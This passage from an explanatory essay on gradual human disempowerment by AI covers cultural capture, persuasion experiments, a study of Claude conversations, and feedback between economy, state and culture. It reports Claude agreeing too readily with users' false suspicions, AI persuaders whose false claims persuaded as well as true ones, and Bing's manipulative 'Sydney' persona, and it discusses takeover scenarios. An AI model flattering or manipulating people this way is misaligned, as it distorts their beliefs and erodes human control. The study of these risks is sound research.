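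Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the thesis. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs. Their AI systems do not seek power, but they are misaligned enough to spend more than 99% of what they produce on things people do not value. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. Some people see what is happening, while others deny it or come to believe the AI systems deserve the resources.

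He found this more persuasive than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because people could have millions of AI researchers work on alignment while it was happening. In this scenario, a survey of share ownership could still show that people formally owned every company, even though they received less than a hundredth of what the companies produced.

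## Who shapes what people want

Some of the people in Davidson's scenario would say in a survey that they are satisfied, because they have come to believe that the AI systems deserve what they take. Kulveit and colleagues include culture, the economy and the state among the large systems that people could lose influence over. Unlike the other two, culture also forms the beliefs and wishes by which people judge all three.

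### Ideas and the people who carry them

Cultural evolution is the gradual change in what a population believes, values and does as people learn from one another. Ideas vary; bakers, for example, make bread in different ways. Some spread further than others, perhaps because apprentices copy the baker whose shop is always full. An idea, such as a recipe, persists only while somebody remembers, uses or teaches it.

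*Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms* (Cofnas, 2018) summarises Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's theory of this process, in which learning biases, natural selection and random forces drive cultural change. Learning biases lead people to pick up some kinds of content more readily than others, or to copy in some situations and not in others. Natural selection favours individuals and groups whose ideas help them survive and reproduce. A random force might be a storm that drowns an island's only boatbuilder, so that nobody there can build boats any more.

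Copying others is usually sensible. According to *History as evolution* (2021), it is hard or impossible for each person to work out the best action alone, so relying on tradition works well as long as a society's surroundings stay fairly stable. Culture also accumulates more knowledge than anyone could learn in a lifetime.

Until now, ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, which has limited how harmful an idea could be. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. But this limit is weak. Smoking, for example, kills many smokers, but slowly enough that they have decades to pass on the habit. Even Davidson agrees that culture has had to keep people alive and productive, and that it would no longer have to if AI systems did the work.

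### Different selection and faster change

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes three parts of this process that AI systems can now take over. AI systems produce stories, images and analysis. They select what people see, as recommendation algorithms did long before chatbots. As companions, tutors and therapists, they also take part in the conversations where people work out what they think.

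This could change which ideas survive. Suppose that for every 100 members, a sect like the Shakers recruits 5 people a year and loses 10. It shrinks by 5% a year and halves in about 14 years. Now suppose that AI systems also recruit 1,000 people a year for it, however few members are left, perhaps because a company earns a commission. Membership settles at the size *N* where losses equal gains:

0.05 × N = 1,000

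which gives 20,000 members. The sect is as bad for its members as before, but it no longer disappears. A rich patron could always have paid missionaries to do the same, but the missionaries would have been people who could lose their faith.

If the original sect gained and lost members ten times as fast, it would only shrink sooner. Faster change becomes dangerous when evidence of harm still arrives as slowly as it does now. Cigarettes had been popular for decades before researchers showed, around 1950, how strongly they were linked to lung cancer. If a new habit like smoking appeared every year, people could take up dozens before learning what the first had done to them. Tradition would also help less, because it is a good guide only in stable surroundings.

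Sahoo's example of AI systems spreading a piece of culture is "Sydney", an emotional and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users coaxed it out, and people described it in articles and posts that probably became training material for later models. Researchers then found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave in a similar way. But the spread still depended mostly on people, who drew out the persona and wrote about it. The copies of a language model that settled on a shared letter needed less help from people, but agreeing on a letter is much simpler than developing a way of life.

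### Satisfaction as evidence

An economy or a state could become better aligned with its people by giving them more of what they want, or by changing their wants to match what it already gives them.

Suppose 30% of parents in a town are content with how much time their children spend with AI companions. Ten years later, the children spend twice as long with them and 90% of parents are content. We couldn't tell from these figures alone why more parents are content. The companions may have improved, or the parents may have found that their earlier worries were mistaken. Or they may have learned to want whatever the companies supply, which would be Lukes's third dimension of power if somebody had arranged it.

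Sahoo concludes that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice because people judge their culture by preferences that the culture formed. They may therefore never feel the loss that would make them resist, and boycotts, public consultations and elections may not help. Sahoo contrasts this with losing a job or an effective vote, which people notice.

The contrast seems too strong, because rising wealth can hide a falling share of economic influence as well. Contentment doesn't prove either that people are in control or that something has captured them, so anyone who suspects capture needs other evidence. Such evidence may exist, because people rarely all change at once. Grandparents and foreigners may object to what parents now accept. People can also dislike their own wishes, as smokers do when they want a cigarette but wish they didn't.

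### Telling learning from capture

Everyone's wishes have outside influences, so influence alone cannot show that people have lost control. How the influence works matters more.

A girl's parents and teachers make her learn the violin. At seven she wants to stop, and at twenty she is glad they insisted. Her gladness is weak evidence that they were right, because a girl who grew up in a closed sect might be equally glad of her upbringing. A better sign is whether her education made her more able to reject what it taught her. A good school teaches pupils to read books their teachers disagree with, and some pupils grow up to think the school was wrong. If nobody ever left a school with such doubts, we should be suspicious of it, even if every former pupil were happy.

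Advertising can inform or merely attract. An advertisement that gives the price of a pair of shoes works partly because the price is true, and customers would find out at the till if it were false. One that links a perfume with youth works just as well whatever is in the bottle. Buyers have some protection because they know somebody is selling to them and that rival brands are advertising too.

But rivals' messages cancel out only where they differ. Two car companies push buyers toward different cars, but both make owning a car seem more normal. Similarly, AI companies could compete fiercely over which assistant people use while all encouraging people to consult one about more and more of their lives, without any company having to intend the combined effect.

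A trusted AI adviser is the hardest case. Suppose a man has consulted one for ten years about money, friendships and how to vote, and its advice has usually been good. He once wanted a demanding career and now wants a quiet life near his parents, and that change may be wise. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that deferring to someone, changing one's behaviour and losing a skill need not be disempowering. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not worse off in any way that matters here.

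We would want to know whether the adviser would have argued for the career if the career had suited him better, and whether he could have noticed if it failed to. He could ask it for the strongest case against its advice, or ask friends or another AI system the same question. These checks would be much weaker if his friends used the same adviser and the other system ran on the same model.

A change in what someone wants is therefore closer to learning if it would not have happened without good reasons and leaves the person able to find objections and act on them. It is closer to capture if it would have happened without good reasons and makes objections harder to find. Most people's loyalty to a football team is closer to capture by this standard, but it does no harm, so the distinction matters mainly for wishes that affect people's lives or their say in how institutions run.

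### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, over eight days in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers count someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs before the environment, or write her a public comment that does not express her view. Because transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, the researchers mostly measured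 the potential for such harm. Claude models rated this potential on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, a rather lenient standard.

Severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would amount to 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

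Claude most often distorted users' view of reality by agreeing too readily with what they already suspected, for example that people were stalking them, and the users then built on its agreement. The distortion seldom began with Claude inventing something. In other conversations, people asked Claude to write complete messages to a partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, which they often showed by expressing regret. One typical remark about a message Claude had drafted was "it wasn't me".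 The ratings thus reflected only the harm that users had noticed, which is a small example of the difficulty with satisfaction surveys.

Ratings also matter because developers train chatbots on people's preferences, which could make these patterns more common. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which scores possible answers roughly as people would. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers the model scored highest barely changed how often Claude gave disempowering answers. Training of this kind may therefore do little to worsen the problem, but it does not remove it. Moderate and severe cases became more common among rated conversations during 2025, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings or users had become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

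The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not track someone like the man with the adviser over ten years. Its definition could also miss his case because it compares people's actions with their deeper values. If ten years of advice had changed those values, his actions would still match them.

### Fourteen minutes of argument

Many of the people in those conversations had asked for the chatbot's verdict. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI systems can change the minds of people who had not asked for one. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.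 The AI systems moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Many of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. They did not improve significantly, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

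AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants' judgments of whether their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

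This looks more like capture than learning, because the conversations might have been about as persuasive if more of the claims had been false. But the researchers did not deliberately vary accuracy, so this is an inference from correlations. Some of the AI systems were also more accurate than the human persuaders, and a person who hears thirty true claims about a policy may have learned something.

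The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to an AI system increased the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser from a firm that had fundraised for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among participants who rated their opinions again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to change what a person wants in life. People who talk to AI systems every day might respond differently, which these experiments did not test.

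In each experiment, somebody told the AI system what to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could go to whoever can deploy the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their systems argue for. Either outcome would concentrate power. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals.

### Words and web pages

Changes in vocabulary offer a way to check whether AI systems influence people's habits without anyone intending it. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", much more than people did. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that, on average, words typical of AI became 15.1% more common in news writing between 2020–21 and 2023–24, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. The AI words rose in 26 languages and fell in 8. But a rise in print shows little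 about people's own habits, because writers may have pasted in a chatbot's text. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) avoided this problem by using unscripted podcasts.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, did the same with 824,634 podcast episodes. They compared the use of each word with that of a blend of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The use of "delve" did not rise in sports podcasts.

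They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two possible words for an object, such as "mug" rather than "cup". Afterwards, the participants did unrelated puzzles for three minutes, then described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

"Delve" later fell to 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts, though "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. People may have avoided "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing, which would show that they can resist an influence when they notice it. But newer models also use the word less, so speakers may have met it less often. A favourite word is easy to spot, but a slow change in how much people value privacy, or having a say at work, would be much harder to trace to a chatbot.

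AI systems also supply more of what people read. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for errors in AI-detection software. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

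The estimate counts pages rather than readers, and includes pages that a person wrote and a language model revised, so it does not mean that AI supplies a quarter of what people read. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as those of large institutions and platforms, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include many small businesses and personal sites. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found signs of AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers.

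The web is also a main source of training text for new models, so older models can pass on their style and conventions through the pages they generate, even if few people read those pages or adopt anything from them. In that limited sense, some culture already has non-human carriers.

### Whether buyers would keep culture on their side

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that AI systems may produce most culture but argues that people can still select it. If people have much more money than AI systems, they will decide which films, news and companions are worth making. He expects some products to exploit people's weaknesses, as he thinks some apps already do, but he also expects the people they exploit to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish. In Boyd and Richerson's terms, he is relying on a learning bias towards successful people.

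Kulveit replied that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely sets them. Whoever produces most of the culture would then shape what people spend their money on. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson answered that people would still own and control the AI systems that made the culture. Duvenaud thought this would not help much, because people already publish clickbait to make money. The owners might be shareholders in companies competing to make the most clickable content, and none of them would choose where the culture as a whole went.

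A commenter offered Davidson a different defence. French aristocrats read Voltaire even though he attacked their privileges, because hardly anyone who flattered them was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Suppose groups friendly to human interests fund 1% of content, and groups that want to hand power to AI systems fund the other 99%. Even that small share might be enough to make content that is just as engaging. If people found the pro-human content more appealing, they would choose it over the rest.

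The commenter is probably right that talent would no longer be scarce, but people also have to come across the content. If a feed picked at random among equally engaging posts, only one in a hundred would be pro-human. Readers could find more by searching, or by choosing a feed that searched for them, as long as they still wanted to. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that how often people see something tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is. And whether people find pro-human content more appealing depends on their tastes, which Kulveit says culture has formed.

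The disagreement depends largely on how much of what people want doesn't come from culture. Davidson points to the survival instinct, which would be a strong obstacle to a culture that openly promoted human extinction. Hunger, pain and love for one's children probably work similarly. The wish to have a say in public decisions seems easier for culture to weaken, since many societies have taught most of their members to leave them to a king or a priest. His argument is therefore more convincing about people's survival than about their influence.

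He also doubts that culture would change as radically as the worst scenarios require, because such changes often happen when an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. A commenter in the same discussion replied that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch. The commenter added that spending more and more time with AI systems could change a culture the way mass immigration does.

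Values can also become harmful without AI, through what the economist Robin Hanson calls cultural drift. He argues that as the world's cultures have grown richer and more alike, fewer of them fail because of harmful values, so values can change in ways that eventually damage the societies that hold them. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he explores the idea that modern values are mainly a return to those of foragers, who lived in small groups of near equals. If Hanson is right about drift, this check on harmful values was already weakening before chatbots appeared, and a large change in values over the next few decades would not by itself show that AI had caused it. On his account, nobody was steering culture before AI either, so the protection people stand to lose is mostly implicit and comes from the fact that a culture survives only if enough of its people live to pass it on.

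## How losses in economy, state and culture reinforce one another

People who lose influence over the economy, the state or culture may be able to use the other two to win it back. For example, the market rewarded companies for selling cigarettes, but state policy and cultural change reduced smoking. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965. By the early 2020s about 12% did, largely because governments taxed cigarettes and restricted where people could smoke, and because smoking lost its glamour.

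Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that harmful influence spreads through the connections between systems as easily as helpful influence. Tobacco companies had used the same connections for decades, spending their profits to sway politicians and public attitudes.

### Links that work in both directions

Kulveit and colleagues describe six links among the economy, the state and culture, one in each direction between each pair. Each link can benefit or harm people, as these examples show.

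| Link | Helping people | Harming people |
|---|---|---|
| Economy → state | A union lobbies for safety rules | A company lobbies against them |
| Economy → culture | Subscribers keep a critical newspaper in business | A company buys the newspaper to silence it |
| State → economy | A law bans a dangerous product | A government seizes people's savings |
| State → culture | Schools teach pupils to check claims | Schools teach only the government's version of events |
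| Culture → state | Public anger forces a reform | Prejudice wins votes for a discriminatory law |
| Culture → economy | Stigma stops a harmful industry from hiring good staff | Prejudice keeps a minority out of good jobs |

Lobbying works in much the same way whoever pays for it. The links between economy, state and culture have often served people because people supplied most of the money, work, votes and attention that passed through them. If companies run by AI systems supplied more of the money and attention, these links would do more to promote whatever those companies rewarded.

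### From profits to rules and back

Suppose insurers save £200 million a year by letting AI systems refuse claims. Parliament is considering a bill that would require a person to read every claim before an insurer refuses it. If £20 million of lobbying delays the bill by a year, the insurers are £180 million better off. During that year more insurers switch to AI, so delaying the bill for another year would save the industry £300 million, and it can afford to spend more on lobbying.

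Opposition to the insurers also weakens while the bill is pending. The people who used to read claims find other work, and the union that supported the bill loses their membership fees. Civil servants drafting the details discover that nearly everyone who understands claims handling now works for the insurers. Insurers advertise instant decisions, and customers who have never had a person read their claims see less reason to want one. A member of parliament may oppose the bill even if no lobbyist has met her, because a large insurer pays much of the tax in her constituency.

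This chain could break in several places. Voters angry about wrongful refusals might sway politicians more than donations do, or insurers that kept their human readers might lobby for the bill because it would raise their rivals' costs. AI companies and investors already spend money on both sides of the debate over AI rules. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting more than $100 million into a political network that opposes strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. This spending is evidence that AI money is reaching politics, but not that it has delayed a rule or that a delay has raised anyone's profits.

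### Shifting the burden

Suppose a woman earns £40,000 a year and pays £10,000 of it in tax. AI takes over her job, and the government taxes AI companies to pay her £30,000 a year. She has as much to spend as before. But when she had her job, the government would have lost £10,000 a year if she stopped working, whereas now it would save £30,000 a year if it stopped paying her.

Redistribution restores people's incomes but makes them dependent on a state that no longer relies on them. The state also gains economic leverage over its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change a shifted burden.

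Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue fell sharply, the governor cut the payment by about half, to roughly $1,000. Two years later, voters elected a governor who promised to restore it in full, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula required. So a payment like this can be popular enough to survive and still shrink, and most Alaskans also had wages to live on when theirs did.

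The burden can also shift between culture and politics. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, officials gain more say over what everyone reads. If people then demand more direct votes to restrain those officials, whoever shapes voters' opinions gains more influence over the state.

Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* compares expert discussion of these problems to a shell game, in which a swindler moves a pea between cups. Specialists in one system assume that another system, which they know less well, will provide the solution. For example, an economist may expect the state to tax AI and share out the money, a political scientist may trust an informed public to keep the state honest, and a media scholar may expect paying customers to keep the public informed.

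It can be reasonable to rely on another system, since only governments, for example, can levy taxes. But it is a mistake to assume that each system will be healthy enough to rescue the others when all are weakening. One could test a proposal by asking whether it would still work if the other two systems had already stopped serving people well. A reader of Kulveit's post suggested drawing all the dependencies between the systems in one diagram, so that critics could point out missing arrows.

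### A model of the feedback

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why the strength of the links matters. Suppose that people lose *d* percentage points of influence in each of the three systems directly, for instance because institutions replace staff with AI. In each system, they also lose a fraction *k* of whatever they have lost in each of the other two. If *L* is the total loss in each system, then

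L = d + 2kL

which gives L = d / (1 − 2k).

| k | Total loss in each system | Total if d is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | d | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1.7d | 8 |
| 0.4 | 5d | 25 |
| 0.5 or more | No finite limit | People lose everything unless something outside the model intervenes |

When k is 0.4, the first loss of 5 points causes a further loss of 4 points in each system, which causes another of 3.2, and so on, adding up to 25 points. When k is 0.5, each further loss is as large as the first, so the total keeps growing.

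A loss in one system can also spread to the others. If k is 0.4 and people directly lose 5 points of influence in the economy and none elsewhere, they end up losing about 11 points in the economy and about 7 each in the state and culture.

Nobody knows the value of k, and the real links surely differ and change over time. To study one link, researchers could look for a loss with an outside cause and see whether another system changes afterwards. For example, many American newspapers closed after their advertisers moved online. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) found that local governments then paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow, perhaps because lenders expected less scrutiny of how officials spent the money. This suggests a modest link from culture to the state, although we cannot convert borrowing costs into a value of k.

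Other evidence suggests that a loss in one system can make people more active in another. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. If such votes won back some influence, k for that link could be negative. If k were −0.2 for every link, the total loss in each system would be only 0.7d. But a protest vote does not necessarily give people more say over their jobs.

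Kulveit and colleagues also recommend tracking how much AI systems take part in lobbying and financial regulation, because these activities turn one kind of power into another. If AI systems made it cheaper to turn profits into favourable laws, k would probably rise.

### Whether the same links could protect people

The equation works for gains as well as losses. If k were 0.4, an initial gain of 5 points of influence in each system would grow to 25. Davidson similarly asked, in the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, why the three systems would not help one another to keep serving people, since they start out doing so fairly well. Well-paid readers can support honest newspapers, which help voters choose governments that protect their pay.

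The links therefore cannot explain by themselves why people would lose influence, because something else must first reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each of the three systems has its own incentives that do this. AI companies gain by resisting some regulation, states gain by developing AI before their rivals, and some people who have AI partners want to reduce the stigma attached to them. The argument needs evidence both that such incentives outweigh the ones that favour people and that the links are strong.

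Krueger worried most that people would come to believe it was good to hand AI systems as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could encourage this belief.

His own attempt at a convincing scenario shows how the economy could affect culture. People who distrust AI start fewer AI companies, so they fall behind economically. Those who do start them want to see their own conduct as sensible, so they adopt beliefs that justify it. People with money increasingly believe in handing over control, even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

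Davidson also argues that gradual losses leave time to respond. A coup or an AI takeover might succeed before anyone could stop it, but people could study gradual disempowerment as it happened. He infers that most work on the problem can wait. His argument is strong for losses that people notice early, but weaker if rising incomes hide the loss or if people lose the means to respond before they agree that they need to.

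We can add people's reactions to the model by supposing that they win back a fraction *r* of the loss in each system:

L = d / (1 − 2k + r)

With k at 0.5 and r at 0.3, the total loss is 3.3d, whereas before it was unlimited. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out such reactions. He argues that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, and that they portray society as passive. He points to the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–12 and the Hollywood writers whose 2023 strike won limits on how studios could use AI.

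People may also react to what they expect AI to do. A solvent bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that occurs when expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology exists. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, because their institutions differ.

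The criticism identifies a real gap, because *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses revolt mainly to explain how AI policing could prevent it. But the paper does recommend ways to respond. It also partly answers the point about different countries by arguing that if some limit AI to protect people's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

Some of the processes Jedlička describes could also speed up the losses. People who depend on the AI industry might vote to expand it, and he accepts that a government may strengthen the existing order for decades by suppressing a revolt. He does not estimate how often resistance would succeed. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, so their success is weak evidence about people whose work nobody needs.

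### Slow damage and sudden collapse

People's ability to respond might also decline. If k is 0.55 and r is 0.3, the total loss is 5d. If r falls to 0.2, the total doubles to 10d, and it grows without limit as r approaches 0.1. A steady decline in people's ability to respond could therefore end in a sudden collapse, even if the direct losses never grew.

Raymond Douglas and Owen Cotton-Barratt described such "disempowerment spirals" in a 2025 essay. A criminal gang can take over a city this way by frightening witnesses and bribing police officers, so that each crime makes the next one harder to punish. These spirals need not involve AI, and an honest prosecutor from outside the city might still break this one.

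The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives sudden collapse a larger role. She distinguishes *decisive* risks from AI, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones, in which smaller harms build up until some event brings down a weakened society. In her main scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, the harms include manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. For instance, a country might cope with a cyberattack on its power grid if people trusted official instructions. After years of convincing fake messages, people might ignore those instructions, and the blackout could become a disaster.

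Gradual disempowerment does not need such a trigger. The power supply could keep working and the economy could keep growing while people lost their remaining influence. A government that checked only whether the country could survive shocks might miss this loss. A collapse might even return some influence to the survivors if it destroyed the AI systems that had replaced them.

### What makes a loss irreversible

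A loss of influence is *irreversible* if people can no longer restore it, even by acting together. A loss can last a long time and still be reversible. For example, a country may keep a bad law for a century only because nobody tries to repeal it.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how institutions might reach that point. In the model, an institution loses up to 8% of its ability to question AI recommendations each year by delegating decisions, and another 9% if it leaves that ability unused. At those rates, about 16% would remain after ten years. Below some threshold, the institution would no longer find it worthwhile to rebuild the lost ability. In the simulations, institutions reach the threshold after about 18 years, or 25 if people have formal ways to contest decisions.

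These dates can't be used as forecasts. Sahoo takes the rates from research on other subjects, such as outsourcing and individual memory, and one of the papers cited for the loss of unused skills is called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". The equation also has no term for recovery, so an institution's ability can never rise, which means the model assumes much of the irreversibility it is supposed to explain.

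A loss might be hard to undo for several different reasons. Suppose the insurers were allowed to stop using people to read claims, and twenty years later a large majority wants human readers back. Hardly anyone still has the skill, so new readers would need years of training, though old files and AI tutors could help. The insurers' contracts entitle them to compensation if the rules change. Hospitals rely on instant payments and would soon run out of cash if every claim had to wait for a person. And if the insurers and the government refuse to act, most people can't strike in protest because they have no jobs.

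With time and money, people could rebuild the skills, settle the contracts and replace the payment system. Jedlička uses railway gauge, the distance between the rails, to show how early choices can constrain later ones. Yet in 1886, railway companies in the American South changed the gauge of about 11,500 miles of track in two days. They had agreed on a date and had tens of thousands of workers to move the rails.

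Lost bargaining power is harder to restore than lost skills, because people need bargaining power to get others to spend time and money on the other problems. Votes might be enough if officials and courts still obeyed the result. People who kept their bargaining power could recover from a severe loss of skills, but without it they might be unable to reverse even a change that was technically easy to undo. One reader told Kulveit and colleagues that complete disempowerment was unlikely, but accepted that these feedback loops would make some of today's safeguards difficult to regain once lost.

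## Measuring influence in a distributed system

People would have to notice a loss of influence early enough to act before it became irreversible. Most ways of measuring influence build on the test for effective control, under which someone influences an outcome to the extent that it would have been different if she had chosen differently.

This counterfactual test can mislead when more than one person could have produced the outcome alone. Suppose either of two inspectors can close a bridge, and both decide to close it. If one had chosen differently, the other would still have closed it, so neither seems to have had any influence, even though nobody else took part. But if one had passed the bridge, the other's choice would have decided whether it closed. A fair measure therefore has to consider how much each person's choice would have mattered if others had chosen differently.

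### Counting decisive votes

*Banzhaf power*, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is the share of possible situations in which one person's vote decides the result. With n voters,

power = (combinations of the other votes in which hers is decisive) / 2^(n − 1)

Three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 51, so any two of them can pass it but none can alone. Like the councillors voting on the bridge, each shareholder decides the result when the other two disagree. All three therefore have a power of 1/2, although one holds only 2 of the 100 votes.

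A member of a voting body can also have votes but no influence. In 1965, Banzhaf pointed out that three members of a county board in New York State held 25 of its 115 votes but could never change a result. Any two of the three larger members had a majority, and no larger member could reach one with the support of the smaller members alone.

Now the two large shareholders start using the same AI adviser. Each follows its advice with probability p and otherwise votes as if tossing a coin. They disagree with probability (1 − p²) / 2, which is also the third shareholder's chance of deciding the result.

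| How often each large shareholder follows the adviser | Third shareholder's chance of deciding |
|---|---|
| Never | 50% |
| Half the time | 37.5% |
| Nine times in ten | 9.5% |
| Always | 0% |

The third shareholder has lost all her power by the last row, yet no vote has changed hands.

The adviser may not have gained any power. Both large shareholders may always have wanted high dividends, and the adviser may only be predicting this. In that case, they would vote alike without it, and the third shareholder was powerless before it arrived. But if they vote however it recommends, whoever controls the adviser commands 98 votes. The voting records could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, the shareholders could vote without advice on a random half of the motions. If they still always agreed, the adviser would probably only be predicting what they want, though years of advice could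 have taught them both to want high dividends.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. This makes sense for judging a voting rule, which should be fair whatever people think. But the formula is a poor measure of how much influence people have in practice, and it doesn't account for who wrote the motion.

### Counting the futures a person can choose

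Many kinds of influence do not involve votes. People prefer to own a corkscrew, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, observe, even when they have no bottle to open. *Empowerment* in their technical sense measures the value of having such options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information that an agent's actions could carry into what it later observes:

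empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

Here A is the action, S is the later observation, and I is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. If each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A tenant who can choose among four flats has 2 bits of empowerment. She has 0 bits if every form she could fill in leads to the same flat, however many forms there are.

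Unreliable institutions reduce the figure. If a council asks its residents a yes-or-no question and does what they ask nine times in ten, the residents together have about 0.53 bits of influence. If it does what they ask only half the time, they have none, because their answer has no effect on what happens. If it always does the opposite, they have a full bit, since residents who know this can ask for the reverse of what they want.

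Klyubin and colleagues explain that the figure also depends on how far ahead one looks. Directors who can change nothing this week may be able to replace the whole management within a year. The measure counts only results that people can perceive, so it falls when they cannot find out what their choices did. This makes it suitable for studying AI systems whose decisions are hard to follow.

Its main failure is that it counts results regardless of whether they matter. Someone choosing among 1,024 wallpapers has 10 bits, while an electorate choosing between war and peace has 1. A researcher can avoid this by recording only war and peace, but then she has decided for everyone which results count. The calculation is also demanding, especially for something as complicated as a country. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the usual method as too slow even for a robot to use while it moves.

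People can lose empowerment without anyone removing their options, because other people's actions can drown out theirs. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the other agents' actions as noise. With one kind of action, a simple version of their formula is

empowerment = ½ × log₂(1 + own strength / (background noise + interference from others))

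An agent with a strength of 15 and background noise of 1 has 2 bits of empowerment. If other agents add interference of 14, its empowerment falls to half a bit. The agent can still do everything it did before, but its actions explain much less of what happens to it. One could describe a person among thousands of busy AI agents in the same way. Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums joined by a tendon, each seeking its own empowerment. One pendulum came to dominate when their strengths were unequal, and they cooperated when their strengths were similar.

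### Adding up a population's power

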